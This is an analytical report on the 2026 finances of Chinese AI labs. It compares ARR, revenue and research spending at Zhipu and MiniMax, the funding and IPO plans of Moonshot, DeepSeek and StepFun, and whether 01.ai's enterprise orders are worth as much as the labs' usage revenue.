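MiniMax started with consumer apps. The best known are Hailuo AI, which generates video, and Talkie, which offers AI characters to talk to. The company's revenue rose by 283.1 per cent to $117 million in the first half of 2026, again more than in the whole of 2025. App revenue doubled to $43 million but fell from 69.7 to 36.6 per cent of the total. Revenue from the developer platform and other business services overtook it, growing from $9 million to $74 million. MiniMax attributes this growth to more paying users, more API calls and the quick success of a subscription called the Token Plan.

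MiniMax's gross margin rose from 12.1 to 17.9 per cent, which the company attributes to greater efficiency in the computers that run its models. It doesn't break the margin down by line of business, so the calculation made for Zhipu can't be repeated. MiniMax probably avoided a fall in margin like Zhipu's because it had no large, profitable installation business for its other sales to outgrow. It also spent 18 per cent less on sales and marketing than a year earlier, so the growth didn't come from heavier advertising.

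MiniMax earned 60.8 per cent of its revenue outside mainland China, down from 71.8 per cent, because domestic sales grew even faster than foreign ones. Chief executive Yan Junjie wants the company to compete as a model maker and as a product platform.

### Annualised revenue since June

The half-year figures were out of date by the time the companies published them. On 31 August Zhipu's managers put its annualised recurring revenue (ARR) for August at $1.6 billion, 财新网 reported in *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). According to 虎嗅网, they had multiplied the month's revenue by twelve, so August alone brought in about $133 million, nearly as much as the whole first half of the year.

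Zhipu's July figure must have a different basis. 华尔街见闻's *报道：智谱ARR达到10亿美元，半年增长15倍* (2026), which carried a report by 36Kr, put ARR at $1 billion that month, and Zhipu's managers later gave the same number for early July. If it were June's revenue multiplied by twelve, June would have brought in $83 million, two-thirds of all API sales in the half-year. The company more likely projected the figure from its most recent days or weeks, when sales were rising fast.

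By mid-September, Zhipu's ARR had reached $1.8 billion. That figure covers all of its businesses, while 虎嗅网 describes the August figure as covering only the online platform, so part of the increase may come from the wider definition. Zhipu also raised its year-end target from $2.4 billion to $3 billion. Li (2026) explained in *Z.ai's next growth engine starts where compute scarcity ends* that new financing had eased the company's shortage of computing power. Wallstreetcn cautions that the target is a management figure based on annualised orders and won't match accounting revenue exactly.

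Zhipu told the same analysts that it had taken more than 1 billion yuan of orders for workplace uses within a month of releasing GLM-5.3 in August. Cybersecurity is the most advanced of these uses, and more than 100 security companies have connected GLM models to their products. Zhipu had said in its half-year results that its work in law, finance and education was at too early a stage to produce significant revenue.

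MiniMax's ARR for August was $800 million, according to 财新网's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026), which doesn't explain how the figure was calculated. The research firm Sacra gives the same figure as its own estimate, up from $100 million at the end of 2025. If MiniMax also calculates ARR by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve, its August revenue was about $67 million, compared with an average of $19 million a month in the first half.

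MiniMax's earlier figures don't fit that method well. Sacra puts annualised revenue at more than $150 million in February and $400 million by April, or at least $12.5 million and $33 million a month. If May and June had only matched April, second-quarter revenue would have been $100 million, leaving less than $17 million for the first quarter. February's revenue, plus January's at the December rate, would have exceeded that even before counting March. Sales may have dipped after April, or the April figure may be too high. MiniMax may also count subscriptions and orders before they appear in its accounts. Its $800 million is therefore harder to interpret than Zhipu's August figure.

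### Research spending and gross profit

Neither company's gross profit comes close to covering its research spending. Zhipu spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development in the half-year, 8.5 times its gross profit. MiniMax spent $297 million, 14 times its gross profit. The gap is also widening. 虎嗅网 calculated that the increase in Zhipu's gross profit covered less than 30 per cent of the increase in its research spending. MiniMax's gross profit rose by $17 million, about 10 per cent of the $173 million increase in its research spending.

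Both companies say that revenue is growing faster than research costs. For each yuan of revenue, Zhipu spent 8.4 yuan on research in the first half of 2025 and 2.2 yuan a year later. MiniMax's research spending fell as a share of revenue from about 409 per cent to 255 per cent, according to *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%* (卜, 2026). These ratios will keep improving as long as sales grow quickly from a small base, but both companies' losses grew, and they have to cover those losses in cash.

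Zhipu also points to its "compute multiplier", the API revenue it earns for each yuan spent on computing, whether for training or for serving customers. The multiplier rose about fourteenfold in a year while API revenue grew 28-fold, which implies that spending on computing roughly doubled. That is still a good result, but it is less surprising than it sounds because API revenue started from almost nothing.

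GLM-5.3 has the same size and structure as GLM-5.2, but Zhipu improved it with a month of extra training on long tasks. On the company's own coding test, it completed over 50 per cent more tasks than GLM-5.2. If a lab can improve a model without repeating pre-training, it can keep its customers for less money. Critics had accused Zhipu of doing only this later stage of training. Yicai's *期内亏损收窄 智谱强调收入构成转变并回应算力储备与行业竞争* (2026) reports that Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, answered on the results call that just adding parameters brings limited gains when computing power is limited.

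The saving may not last. In the same results, Zhipu acknowledges that pre-training sets the upper limit on a model's intelligence, and that once later training stops producing gains, they will have to come from the base model again. Zhipu is already training its next base model.

Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026) reported that Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, expects the price of any given level of intelligence to keep falling, while models that can do new kinds of work still command a premium. Zhipu gave an example of falling prices in August, when it released GLM-5.3-Flash, which it says outperforms June's GLM-5.2 at a tenth of the price. This partly supports Lee, since a model that stops improving soon becomes a commodity. It also explains why the labs think they must keep improving their models. Their high prices depend on the next model, so research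 is closer to a running cost than a one-time investment.

At a gross margin of 24.6 per cent, six months of sales at Zhipu's August rate would produce about 1.3 billion yuan of gross profit, well short of the 2.13 billion it spent on research in the first half. If sales reached the year-end target of $3 billion a year, the same margin would produce about 2.5 billion yuan every six months, slightly more than the company spent on research, sales and administration in the first half.

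Research spending is unlikely to stay at that level. Zhipu told analysts that the September financing corresponds to about 30 billion yuan of spending on computing, 40 per cent of it for training and research. That 12 billion yuan is more than five times Zhipu's entire research budget for the half-year, although the accounts will probably spread the cost of the chips over several years.

MiniMax is further from covering its research costs. At a margin of 17.9 per cent, it would need annual sales of about $3.3 billion, four times its ARR in August, to pay for research at the first-half rate. It is counting on cheaper computing to raise its margin and on demand to raise its sales. Yan argues that AI is not yet a zero-sum market, because each year's new business is far larger than all the business that existed before.

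## How Moonshot and DeepSeek are paying for frontier models before listing

Zhipu and MiniMax can cover their losses by selling new shares on the stock market. Moonshot and DeepSeek are not listed, so they have had to sell shares privately. Moonshot raised at least $5.5 billion between May and July 2026 and closed another round by October. DeepSeek raised about $22 billion in two rounds, including roughly $3 billion from its founder, Liang Wenfeng.

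Most of these figures come from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, The Wall Street Journal and other outlets, often while the companies were still negotiating. Several valuations were first reported as asking prices, weeks before investors paid them.

### Moonshot's funding rounds and the release of K3

In early June, Moonshot was seeking a valuation of $30 billion, seven times its valuation six months earlier (Dina, 2026, *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months*). That implies an earlier valuation of a little over $4 billion. The table lists the company's 2026 funding rounds alongside its model releases and ARR.

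| 2026 | Funding | Models and sales |
|---|---|---|
| January–February | Three rounds; valuation rises from $10 billion to $18 billion | |
| May | Over $2 billion raised at a valuation of $20 billion | |
| June | New round opens at $31.5 billion | ARR passes $300 million |
| July | That round closes with $3.5 billion raised; talks start on another at $50 billion | K3 released around the 17th, weights on the 27th |
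| August | | ARR passes $1 billion |
| October | Last private round reported complete on the 6th, at about $50 billion | K3.1 Pro released on the 23rd |

The information on the early rounds comes from 红星资本局's *月之暗面已完成IPO前最后一轮融资* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) names the delivery company Meituan, the state-owned phone operator China Mobile and the private equity firm CPE as backers of the May round. Moonshot's other shareholders include Alibaba, Tencent and the venture capital firms IDG Capital and HSG.

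Moonshot's June round at $31.5 billion and July round at $35 billion, which 红星资本局 counts separately, were almost certainly the same round. The first figure is the pre-money valuation, which excludes the new investment, and adding the $3.5 billion that investors put in gives $35 billion. *China's Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO* (Jiang, 2026) cites a source who said on 22 July that a round had closed at $30 billion, which is probably the pre-money valuation rounded down. Moonshot sold about a tenth of the company in each of the May and July rounds.

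K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, came close to the best American models. Moonshot was already asking for a $30 billion valuation more than a month before K3's release, so the release can't explain that figure, though some investors may have seen early results.

K3 may have affected investor demand. Moonshot had sought $1 billion to $2 billion, according to *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline gives the valuation in Singapore dollars. It raised $3.5 billion. Within a week of K3's release, it was arranging another round at a valuation of up to $50 billion, as Dina (2026) reported in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise*.

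The rise from $35 billion to $50 billion followed K3, but Moonshot's sales were also growing very fast that summer, and the two effects are hard to separate. Moonshot had told investors that the round would close on 27 August, but it was still raising money in mid-September. By October, investors had paid roughly the price it had asked for in July, although Zhipu's listed shares had fallen sharply in between. Private investors either thought Moonshot's growth made up for the weaker market or had settled on a price before the market fell.

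The public reception of K3.1 Pro can't have helped the funding round, because The Next Web reported its release on 23 October, more than two weeks after the news that the round was complete.

### What Moonshot told its investors about sales

Private investors rarely explain their decisions in public, so what a company told them is often the best guide to why they invested. Moonshot emphasised developers' use of its models, telling prospective investors in June that ARR had passed $300 million and that API fees made up more than 70 per cent of revenue and were still rising as a share. 钛媒体's *Kimi估值升至315亿美元，ARR突破3亿美元，收入曲线现Anthropic早期特征*, a short item on a Chinese technology site, compares this with the early growth of Anthropic, the American maker of Claude. In both cases, developers used the models more, more people abroad paid for them, and better models allowed the company to raise its prices.

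The August figure fits that account. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot told investors its ARR had passed $1 billion and that it was aiming for $2 billion by the end of the year. 杨 (2026) relays the report in *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* and attributes the growth to Kimi subscriptions and to the models Moonshot runs online for customers. If Moonshot calculates ARR by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve, it earned about $25 million in June and $83 million in August. That would put it between MiniMax and Zhipu for August. But Moonshot's method isn't known and its accounts aren't public, so nobody outside the company can check how much of this becomes recognised revenue or what it costs to earn.

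On 18 July Moonshot's president, Zhang Yutong, wrote on social media that ARR from businesses had grown several times over since the release of K3, according to 红星资本局. K3 had been out for about a day, so this yearly figure was projected from a day or two of sales and is a poor guide to revenue for the full year.

Demand was strong. 钛媒体's *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？* reports that Kimi stopped taking new users on the evening of 19 July, two days after the release. China Money Network says the model's popularity strained Moonshot's computing capacity. Zhipu ran into the same limit with its coding subscription. Both companies needed money for chips to make more sales as well as to build their next models, which helps explain why Moonshot went straight from one funding round into another.

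Moonshot can also earn money when other companies run K3. Its licence lets anyone download the weights, but a business that earns more than $20 million within twelve months from selling access to the model must sign a separate agreement. In August Reuters reported talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about a 30 per cent share of revenue. A deal would bring in money without Moonshot having to buy more chips, but it could meet political resistance because a White House official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips.

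### Moonshot's route to Hong Kong

On 10 June, 郭 (2026) wrote in *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* that Moonshot had more than 10 billion yuan in cash and was in no hurry to list. But by late July, the company had asked all its shareholders to approve a Hong Kong listing, possibly within six months. Moonshot thought the time was right because its ARR had reached $300 million, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Hong Kong Economic Journal.

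Moonshot also needed the money. Ten billion yuan, about $1.5 billion, is a third of what Zhipu plans to spend on computing from its September financing alone. The Financial Times reported in August that Moonshot wanted the IPO to pay for expansion and its next stage of model development, and that it was bringing in state-backed investors in the hope of winning regulators' approval (summarised in 杨, 2026, *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构*). Moonshot gave these investors a stake in a leading lab partly because it needed their standing with the government.

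Its venture capital backers, such as IDG Capital and HSG, want a listing because they eventually have to return money to their own investors, and they can sell listed shares much more easily than private ones.

LatePost reported the confidential application on 2 September. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* relayed the news and added that Moonshot had to unwind its overseas holding company first. China Money Network estimated the offering at $3 billion on 3 September. A day later, 金融界's *月之暗面据悉计划今年在香港进行IPO 寻求募资至多50亿美元* (2026) put it at up to $5 billion and reported that Moonshot had appointed Bank of America as overall coordinator, with Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and the Chinese investment bank CICC also involved. At a valuation of $50 billion, a $5 billion offering would again be about a tenth of the company.

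Ruberry (2026) wrote on 10 September, in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, that Moonshot was considering selling shares in both Hong Kong and Shanghai. The company needed cash and worried that the number of companies waiting to list in Hong Kong would cause delays. Reports from October mention only Hong Kong.

Moonshot's expected listing date has moved from 2026 to early 2027. In July the company hoped to list as early as 2026, and 金融界 still reported a 2026 listing in early September, although two of the Financial Times' sources had said in August that it might have to wait until 2027. now財經's *【月之暗面】彭博:擬明年首季港IPO 估值500億美元* (2026), relaying Bloomberg on 6 October, puts the IPO in the first quarter of 2027 and says first meetings with investors could begin in October. Bloomberg's sources said the timing could still change.

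### How High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek

Until June 2026, Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for DeepSeek's research. Gordon (2026) judges in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* that High-Flyer could have financed years of AI research without outside capital. DeepSeek could therefore give away the models that upset 01.ai's plans in early 2025 without outside investors asking when it would make money.

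The arrangement made it harder for DeepSeek to keep staff. Rival start-ups were offering its researchers stock options that looked more valuable with every funding round. DeepSeek had no outside shareholders and so no agreed price for its shares, which made such offers hard to match. Gordon mentions reports that the lab raised money partly for this reason.

DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June. It raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation of more than $50 billion, according to *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026). Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself, about 40 per cent of the total, so outside investors got roughly a tenth of the company or less.

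Commercial investors, including Tencent, the online retailer JD.com and the battery maker CATL, also accepted unusual terms. They received no voting rights and agreed not to sell their shares for five years, according to Gordon's summary of a report by The Information. The state-owned National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund received voting rights and could sell at any time. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) lists Tencent and CATL as the largest outside backers.

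If the five years run in full, the commercial investors can't sell before the middle of 2031, even if DeepSeek lists in 2027. They can't have been counting on a quick profit from the IPO, and without votes they can't push the lab towards products that make money sooner. Liang offered them research. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that in the month before the round closed, Liang repeatedly told investors he remained committed to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

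Moonshot pitched investors on its sales growth, while DeepSeek asked them to trust its founder and his researchers. Tencent, JD.com and CATL may also hope that a stake brings them closer to DeepSeek, although Gordon mentions no special access to its models. The state fund is the only outside investor in his account that got any formal influence.

### DeepSeek's second round and its Shanghai plan

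In July, DeepSeek was reportedly looking for new capital again, at a valuation of up to $71 billion, Gordon wrote. China Money Network put its valuation at around $74 billion in early September. By 6 October, according to Euronews, it was raising 80 billion to 100 billion yuan (roughly $12 billion to $15 billion) in a round led by Tencent and CATL.

The Wall Street Journal reported DeepSeek's $15 billion round as complete on 22 October. According to TechNode's report on the story, *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026), this was nearly double the original target, which must have been around $8 billion. Gonzalez (2026) notes in *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* that DeepSeek raised its target twice, and calls the round one of the biggest in China's history.

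TechNode doesn't give a valuation in its summary or say whether the new investors accepted the same terms as those in June. At a valuation of about $74 billion, $15 billion would buy 17 to 20 per cent of the company, depending on whether that valuation includes the new money. This is roughly twice the stake that outsiders got in June, so the terms matter a good deal for Liang's control, though he has given up very little of it if most of the new shares carry no votes.

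DeepSeek may have sold shares because it needed to keep staff, but a much smaller sale would have put a price on employees' options. The need for computing better explains the size of the sale. TechNode says the money will help DeepSeek expand its model development and computing infrastructure, and Gonzalez describes the round as part of an effort to keep up with the leading Western labs. The two rounds total about 150 billion yuan, which even a very successful hedge fund would struggle to supply in four months.

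Kai-Fu Lee had expected DeepSeek to survive partly because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, could pay for it. Liang made the largest single investment in June, but he now shares the cost with some of China's biggest companies and the state.

DeepSeek's expected listing date has moved earlier, while Moonshot's has slipped. According to the October report, DeepSeek is speeding up its preparations and could list early in 2027, before the second-quarter date reported in July. Analysts cited by Gonzalez also expect a listing soon. The two labs could therefore list within weeks of each other, but neither date is firm, and even the October report calls DeepSeek's listing only "potential".

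DeepSeek has just raised $15 billion, so it needs an IPO less urgently than Moonshot does. A listing would make it easier to raise money again, and would give employees' shares a daily price and, eventually, a market where they can be sold. The commercial investors who bought shares in June can't hurry DeepSeek into listing, because their shares are locked up.

The choice of Shanghai probably has more to do with DeepSeek's place in Chinese industrial policy. Gordon says that companies seen as "national champions" tend to list on the mainland first, especially if they are replacing foreign technology that American export controls restrict. His other examples include the memory-chip maker CXMT and the graphics-processor maker Moore Threads. Regulators in Beijing treat a Hong Kong listing as an overseas one, and approval can be uncertain for companies in strategic fields. A Shanghai listing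 gives DeepSeek access to mainland savers but makes it harder to reach foreign investors, who matter more to Moonshot because it has raised dollars abroad.

### StepFun and its suppliers

StepFun has raised less than either company, and from a different kind of investor. In January it raised over 5 billion yuan. 智东西's *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026) lists Tencent, the venture firm 5Y Capital and the electronics manufacturer Huaqin among the main backers. In May a source told Yicai that a round of nearly $2.5 billion was about to close, Lv reported. A month later, 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026) described the round as complete.

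Several investors in the May round make phones or phone parts. Huaqin and Longcheer build devices for other brands, OmniVision makes image sensors, and ZTE sells phones and telecoms equipment. The Hong Kong Investment Corporation, which manages money for the city's government, has also been among StepFun's shareholders, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI startup StepFun nears $2.5 billion funding*.

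The hardware companies are probably paying for strategic access. StepFun focuses on putting its models into devices and says they run in more than 42 million phones and cars. Its partners include the phone makers OPPO, Honor and ZTE and the car maker Geely. 郭 argues that this business is more secure than selling an API. Developers can easily switch to a cheaper API, but a manufacturer that has built a model into a phone's chip or a car's dashboard would find it much harder to replace. A supplier that owns part of StepFun may also learn early what future models will require of its hardware.

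ZTE is both a shareholder and a customer of StepFun. If it chooses StepFun's models partly to support its own investment, those sales are weaker evidence that other phone makers would choose them too.

StepFun had revenue of nearly 500 million yuan in 2025 and expected about 1.2 billion in 2026, 凤凰网科技 reported. Its two funding rounds in 2026 raised more than 20 billion yuan, about 17 times that year's expected revenue. It has kept training models and released a preview of its next base model, Step 5, in September, according to 财新网's *T早报｜长鑫科技第五代技术平台量产* (2026).

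In February Bloomberg reported that StepFun was considering a Hong Kong IPO of about $500 million, possibly within the year. StepFun then raised five times that amount privately. On 8 June The Wall Street Journal reported that StepFun might apply to list that day and that important investors were proposing a valuation of up to $12 billion. 郭 gives a valuation of about $10 billion. In July The Standard still described the application as upcoming, so StepFun either did not apply on 8 June or filed confidentially.

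## Whether 01.ai's orders are worth as much as the labs' usage revenue

Moonshot won over investors with the fast growth in developers' use of its models. 01.ai is seeking money on the strength of its contracts, and its best-known figure is 1.5 billion yuan of orders. At a Peking University event in August 2026, Kai-Fu Lee conceded that enterprise services can't match the explosive growth of consumer products or model calls, but said their customers are less likely to leave. 金融界's *零一万物拟2027赴港IPO，李开复明确表态，满足条件就上市不追高估值* (2026), an automated summary of a report by 凤凰WEEKLY, relayed the remarks.

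Labs sell to large companies too. *杭州国资投资数亿元，李开复的零一万物加速冲刺IPO* (2026), an October commentary from 财经网, cites Anthropic in support of 01.ai's case. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and over 70 per cent of its core revenue came from businesses that pay more than $100,000 a year. But Anthropic sells the use of its own models and coding tool, so its growth is good evidence that businesses will spend heavily on usage and has little bearing on the kind of contracts 01.ai signs.

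### What 01.ai has reported

01.ai signed orders worth about 500 million yuan in 2025 and had audited revenue of 250 million, more than double the 2024 figure that Lee gave LatePost. The 2025 figures are less directly sourced, since they appeared in 虎嗅网's May introduction to Lee's anniversary speech but not in the speech. 虎嗅网 attributed them to Lee in its sceptical July article. 01.ai has not published the audited accounts, so outsiders can't see which work the revenue came from or what that work cost.

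The largest cost is probably staff. *曾经最像“中国 OpenAI ”的公司，开始赚政府的钱* (黄, 2026) cites an industry estimate of 200 million to 300 million yuan a year, or roughly 0.8 million to 1.25 million for each of about 240 employees. At the low end, 2025 revenue would have exceeded the payroll by 50 million yuan. But Lee still describes breaking even as a goal, so either the payroll was nearer the high end or 01.ai spent a good deal on other things, such as computing and hardware.

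黄 also writes that nearly half of the orders are annual subscriptions, which is unusual for a Chinese company selling AI to businesses. 01.ai's ARR can't be calculated from that share alone, because it also depends on how long the subscriptions run. A three-year subscription at 10 million yuan a year adds 30 million to orders but only 10 million to ARR. If about half of the 1.5 billion yuan in orders is subscriptions, ARR could be close to 750 million yuan if they all run for one year, or about 250 million if they all run for three.

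### The 1.5 billion yuan and the promised profit

It is unclear whether 01.ai has signed 1.5 billion yuan of orders or is aiming to. In the introduction to the speech, 虎嗅网 wrote that orders had "doubled" to more than 1.5 billion by May 2026, and KrASIA's *01.AI targets 2027 IPO* gives the same total. But in the speech itself, Lee told staff that they must win contracts worth 1.5 billion to 2 billion yuan this year. In the introduction to his June interview with Lee, 宋 wrote that orders for 2026 had already reached 1.5 billion, but one of his questions describes that sum as the year's target. In October 赵, 毛 and 财经网 all called it the target for 2026, and none of them said 01.ai had reached it.

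The 1.5 billion yuan may be a running total. If 01.ai had signed 1 billion yuan of new orders by May, double the 2025 figure, adding the 500 million from 2025 would give 1.5 billion. This would explain why 虎嗅网 wrote "doubled" about a number three times as large. But 宋 assigns the whole 1.5 billion to 2026, which doesn't fit this explanation. 01.ai may also have counted agreements that weren't yet binding. Lee's recorded words support 1.5 billion only as a target, so it seems safest to treat it as a goal that the company may already have reached.

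Lee said in the speech that 01.ai would break even in a quarter of next year, meaning 2027. KrASIA and 虎嗅网's summary of the speech gave the year as 2026, while 钛媒体's *李开复亮出“中国版Palantir”底牌* reported "next year" without specifying a quarter. When a reporter asked in July how 01.ai would break even in 2026, Lee corrected the date and repeated that he meant a quarter of 2027, according to the transcript in 界面新闻's *对话零一万物李开复* (2026). 01.ai could therefore meet the target and still lose money over 2027 as a whole.

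A single quarter is a weak test for a company that depends on large projects, because one client's approval of finished work can add tens of millions of yuan to that quarter's revenue. 黄 also expects 01.ai to use an adjusted figure that excludes share-based pay. The excluded amount could be large, because Lee promised staff 20 million new share options this year and a much bigger grant before the IPO, and accounting rules count such grants as a cost.

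### From contract to cash

Lee told reporters in July that 01.ai bills many of its large orders in stages and recognises the revenue over one to three years. For example, the invented pump maker from earlier signs a 24 million yuan contract in October 2026, with 14 million for installation and 10 million for a two-year subscription. It pays 2.8 million on signing, and 01.ai adds the full 24 million to its orders for 2026.

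Eight engineers then work on the project for nine months, which costs 6 million yuan at 1 million a year each. At the end of June 2027 the client tests the system against the contract and formally accepts it, and 01.ai recognises the 14 million for installation. Under some contracts it could recognise this revenue gradually, for example if the client controls the system as the engineers build it. By the day of acceptance, 01.ai has paid its engineers more than twice what it has received from the client.

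Acceptance also starts the subscription, which 01.ai recognises as revenue month by month. In autumn 2027 the client pays 7 million yuan of the installation fee and 5 million for the first year's subscription. It pays for the second year in summer 2028. The contract lets the client hold back the last 4.2 million until June 2028 in case of faults, but 01.ai doesn't receive the money until January 2029.

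| Year | Orders (million yuan) | Recognised revenue (million yuan) | Cash received (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 24.0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 2027 | 0 | 16.5 | 12.0 |
| 2028 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2029 | 0 | 2.5 | 4.2 |

Suppose the factories' records are worse than expected and the client doesn't accept the system until January 2028. The order is still worth 24 million yuan, but revenue for 2027 falls from 16.5 million to nothing, and keeping the engineers there for another six months costs 4 million.

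The client might also cancel. Lee acknowledged in July that this happens in some industries even after a contract is signed. He said 01.ai's clients valued the company because it supplied technology critical to them and upgraded it every year, but he gave no cancellation rate.

### Why half of 1.5 billion is not a forecast

01.ai's revenue in 2025 was half the value of that year's orders. 黄 applies the same ratio to 1.5 billion yuan of orders and estimates revenue of 700 million to 800 million. 虎嗅网 also writes as if 500 million yuan of orders had become 250 million of revenue.

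But the two figures cover different work. Some of the 2025 revenue probably came from contracts signed in 2024, and at least 250 million yuan of the 2025 orders had not yet become revenue by the end of the year. Nearly all of an order eventually becomes revenue unless the client cancels or renegotiates. The 50 per cent ratio mostly reflects when 01.ai signed its contracts and how long they last.

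Lee's range of one to three years allows a rough estimate of how much of the orders would become revenue in 2026. Suppose 01.ai signs 1.5 billion yuan of orders evenly over the year and earns the revenue from each at a steady rate. The average contract would then run for half a year in 2026. If every contract lasts one year, half of the total, or 750 million yuan, becomes revenue in 2026. If every contract lasts three years, only a sixth does, or 250 million. Some of the revenue left from 2025 orders would be added to this. If 01.ai had signed most of the orders by May, more of the revenue would fall in 2026. If the 1.5 billion includes the 2025 orders, only 1 billion is new, and one-year contracts would turn 500 million of that into 2026 revenue.

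Whether Lee can meet his profit target depends heavily on which of these is closest. 01.ai doesn't publish its gross margin, but Zhipu's on-premises business had a gross margin of 37.9 per cent in the first half of 2026. At that margin, revenue of 750 million yuan would leave 284 million after the direct costs of client work. That is near the top of the estimate for 01.ai's entire payroll, and the direct costs would already include part of that payroll, so breaking even would be quite plausible. Revenue of 250 million would leave only 95 million.

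01.ai would also need enough people to do the work. In 2025, it brought in about 1 million yuan per employee, based on its current headcount. To bring in 750 million, the same staff would each have to bring in three times as much, or 01.ai would have to hire more engineers and pay them before the clients pay. It has already been hiring, and 80 of the 200-odd people who heard the anniversary speech were new.

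### What order value and ARR leave out

Order value doesn't show when 01.ai will finish the work, what the work will cost or when the money will arrive. ARR is also incomplete, because it doesn't show whether customers will still be paying in six months or how much of their money a lab spends on computing.

黄 warns that a few leading government and corporate clients account for most of 01.ai's orders, and that the company is pursuing contracts worth 100 million yuan or more. Fifteen contracts of 100 million yuan would make up the whole 1.5 billion, so losing one would remove about 7 per cent. Lee told 宋 about projects in Wuhan and Neijiang, where local governments are carrying out the national "AI+" policy. 01.ai supplies them with a platform for AI agents and then helps promote it to local companies. Such orders may stop if budgets tighten or the policy changes.

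The market is also fairly small. Lee estimated in July that only 2,000 to 3,000 companies worldwide are suited to 01.ai's products, and said 01.ai had been in contact with 500 or 600 of them over two years. He told 宋 that 10 to 15 per cent of approaches end in a contract. At that rate, the whole market would yield 200 to 450 clients, and any further growth would have to come from selling them more. A lab's API has no comparable limit on customer numbers, since even a single programmer can be a customer.

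虎嗅网 treats the earlier generation of Chinese AI companies, which sold systems such as facial recognition, often to government bodies, as a warning for 01.ai. SenseTime, the best known of them, had a net loss of 4.31 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of 3.77 billion. In 2025 customers still owed it more than 3.3 billion yuan on bills over three years old, close to a full year's revenue. CloudWalk, a smaller company, lost 696 million yuan in 2024 on revenue of 398 million. The losses are an imperfect guide to 01.ai because both companies also paid for research that 01.ai has given up. The unpaid bills are more relevant because 01.ai sells to some of the same kinds of client.

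About half of its business is foreign, which may reduce this risk. 钛媒体 reports that Lee finds clients abroad more willing to pay for subscriptions, but he didn't say how promptly they pay.

Zhipu gets its money from API customers much sooner. The greater danger for a lab is that a rival will offer something similar for less. 宋 wrote in June that token prices were falling while training costs and computing use kept rising. The next month O'Brien (2026) described Moonshot's K3 as "just as good and half the price" in *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own DeepSeek moment*.

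A price cut on that scale would hurt any lab with a thin margin. A lab that earns 100 million yuan a month from its API and spends 75 million on computing would have a margin close to Zhipu's. If it halves its price to keep its customers, the same usage brings in 50 million yuan but still costs 75 million to serve, and its ARR drops from 1.2 billion yuan to 600 million within a month. More usage then adds to the losses, unless the computing cost per token falls by more than a third. Zhipu has so far been able to raise its prices, though a chip shortage may have helped.

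Lee believes customers will switch models easily. He said at the launch that clients used to ask him which model to choose, but now find there are too many and the top of the rankings keeps changing. He expects models to become more like electricity or water. Lee has an interest in this view because 01.ai gains if clients let its software choose the model, but the labs' rapid releases do give customers good reason to keep comparing. Lee doesn't think this makes selling tokens a bad business. He thinks tokens suit jobs where a score of 85 out of 100 is good enough, while 01.ai and Palantir serve jobs that need 99.

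For now, ARR looks like the better guide to future revenue, because Zhipu and MiniMax have published accounts that show usage turning into revenue on a large scale. Orders could still be the better guide to profit, because 01.ai doesn't have to pay for a new frontier model every year. Lee also told staff that its recurring business has high margins and many repeat purchases, though he gave no figures for either.

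Even so, a yuan of orders is worth less to investors than a yuan of ARR. An order counts every year of a contract at once, plus one-off installation fees, while ARR counts a single year of recurring sales. A fairer comparison would use 01.ai's own ARR. If the 1.5 billion yuan of orders exists, the earlier calculation puts that ARR at 250 million to 750 million yuan, or roughly $35 million to $110 million. Zhipu reported ARR of $1.8 billion in September.

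### Whether repeated projects become reusable software

Lee answers doubts about custom work by saying that 01.ai is turning its projects into products. The company began industry by industry, offering to help a mining company increase its reserves or a poultry farmer lose fewer chickens. Lee told 宋 that chief executives in very different industries had much the same problems managing people, money and risk, and that 01.ai developed its newer products to deal with these. 界面新闻 reports that 01.ai prices the Wance platform and the applications separately, like Windows and Office. Lee expects the new products to greatly reduce the work 01.ai's engineers do at each client.

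Lee also argues that AI has made custom work cheaper, which would make reuse matter less. He told 宋 that developers can now turn a custom demonstration into a working product in anything from a day to a month or two, and that customisation may be necessary for growth. But if custom software has become cheaper for 01.ai to build, it has also become cheaper for competitors and clients' own programmers, so prices may fall along with costs. The reuse argument is more reassuring for investors, because a competitor would not have the software and experience that 01.ai had built up.

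虎嗅网 expects public investors to ask where 01.ai's ARR comes from, what share of revenue comes from products, how much of each delivery the company can reuse and whether clients buy again. The most direct evidence of reuse would be the number of engineer-days each successive installation took. If the tenth manufacturer needed half as many as the first, Lee would have a strong case. Separate gross margins for software and installation would then show whether 01.ai keeps the savings or passes them on to clients.

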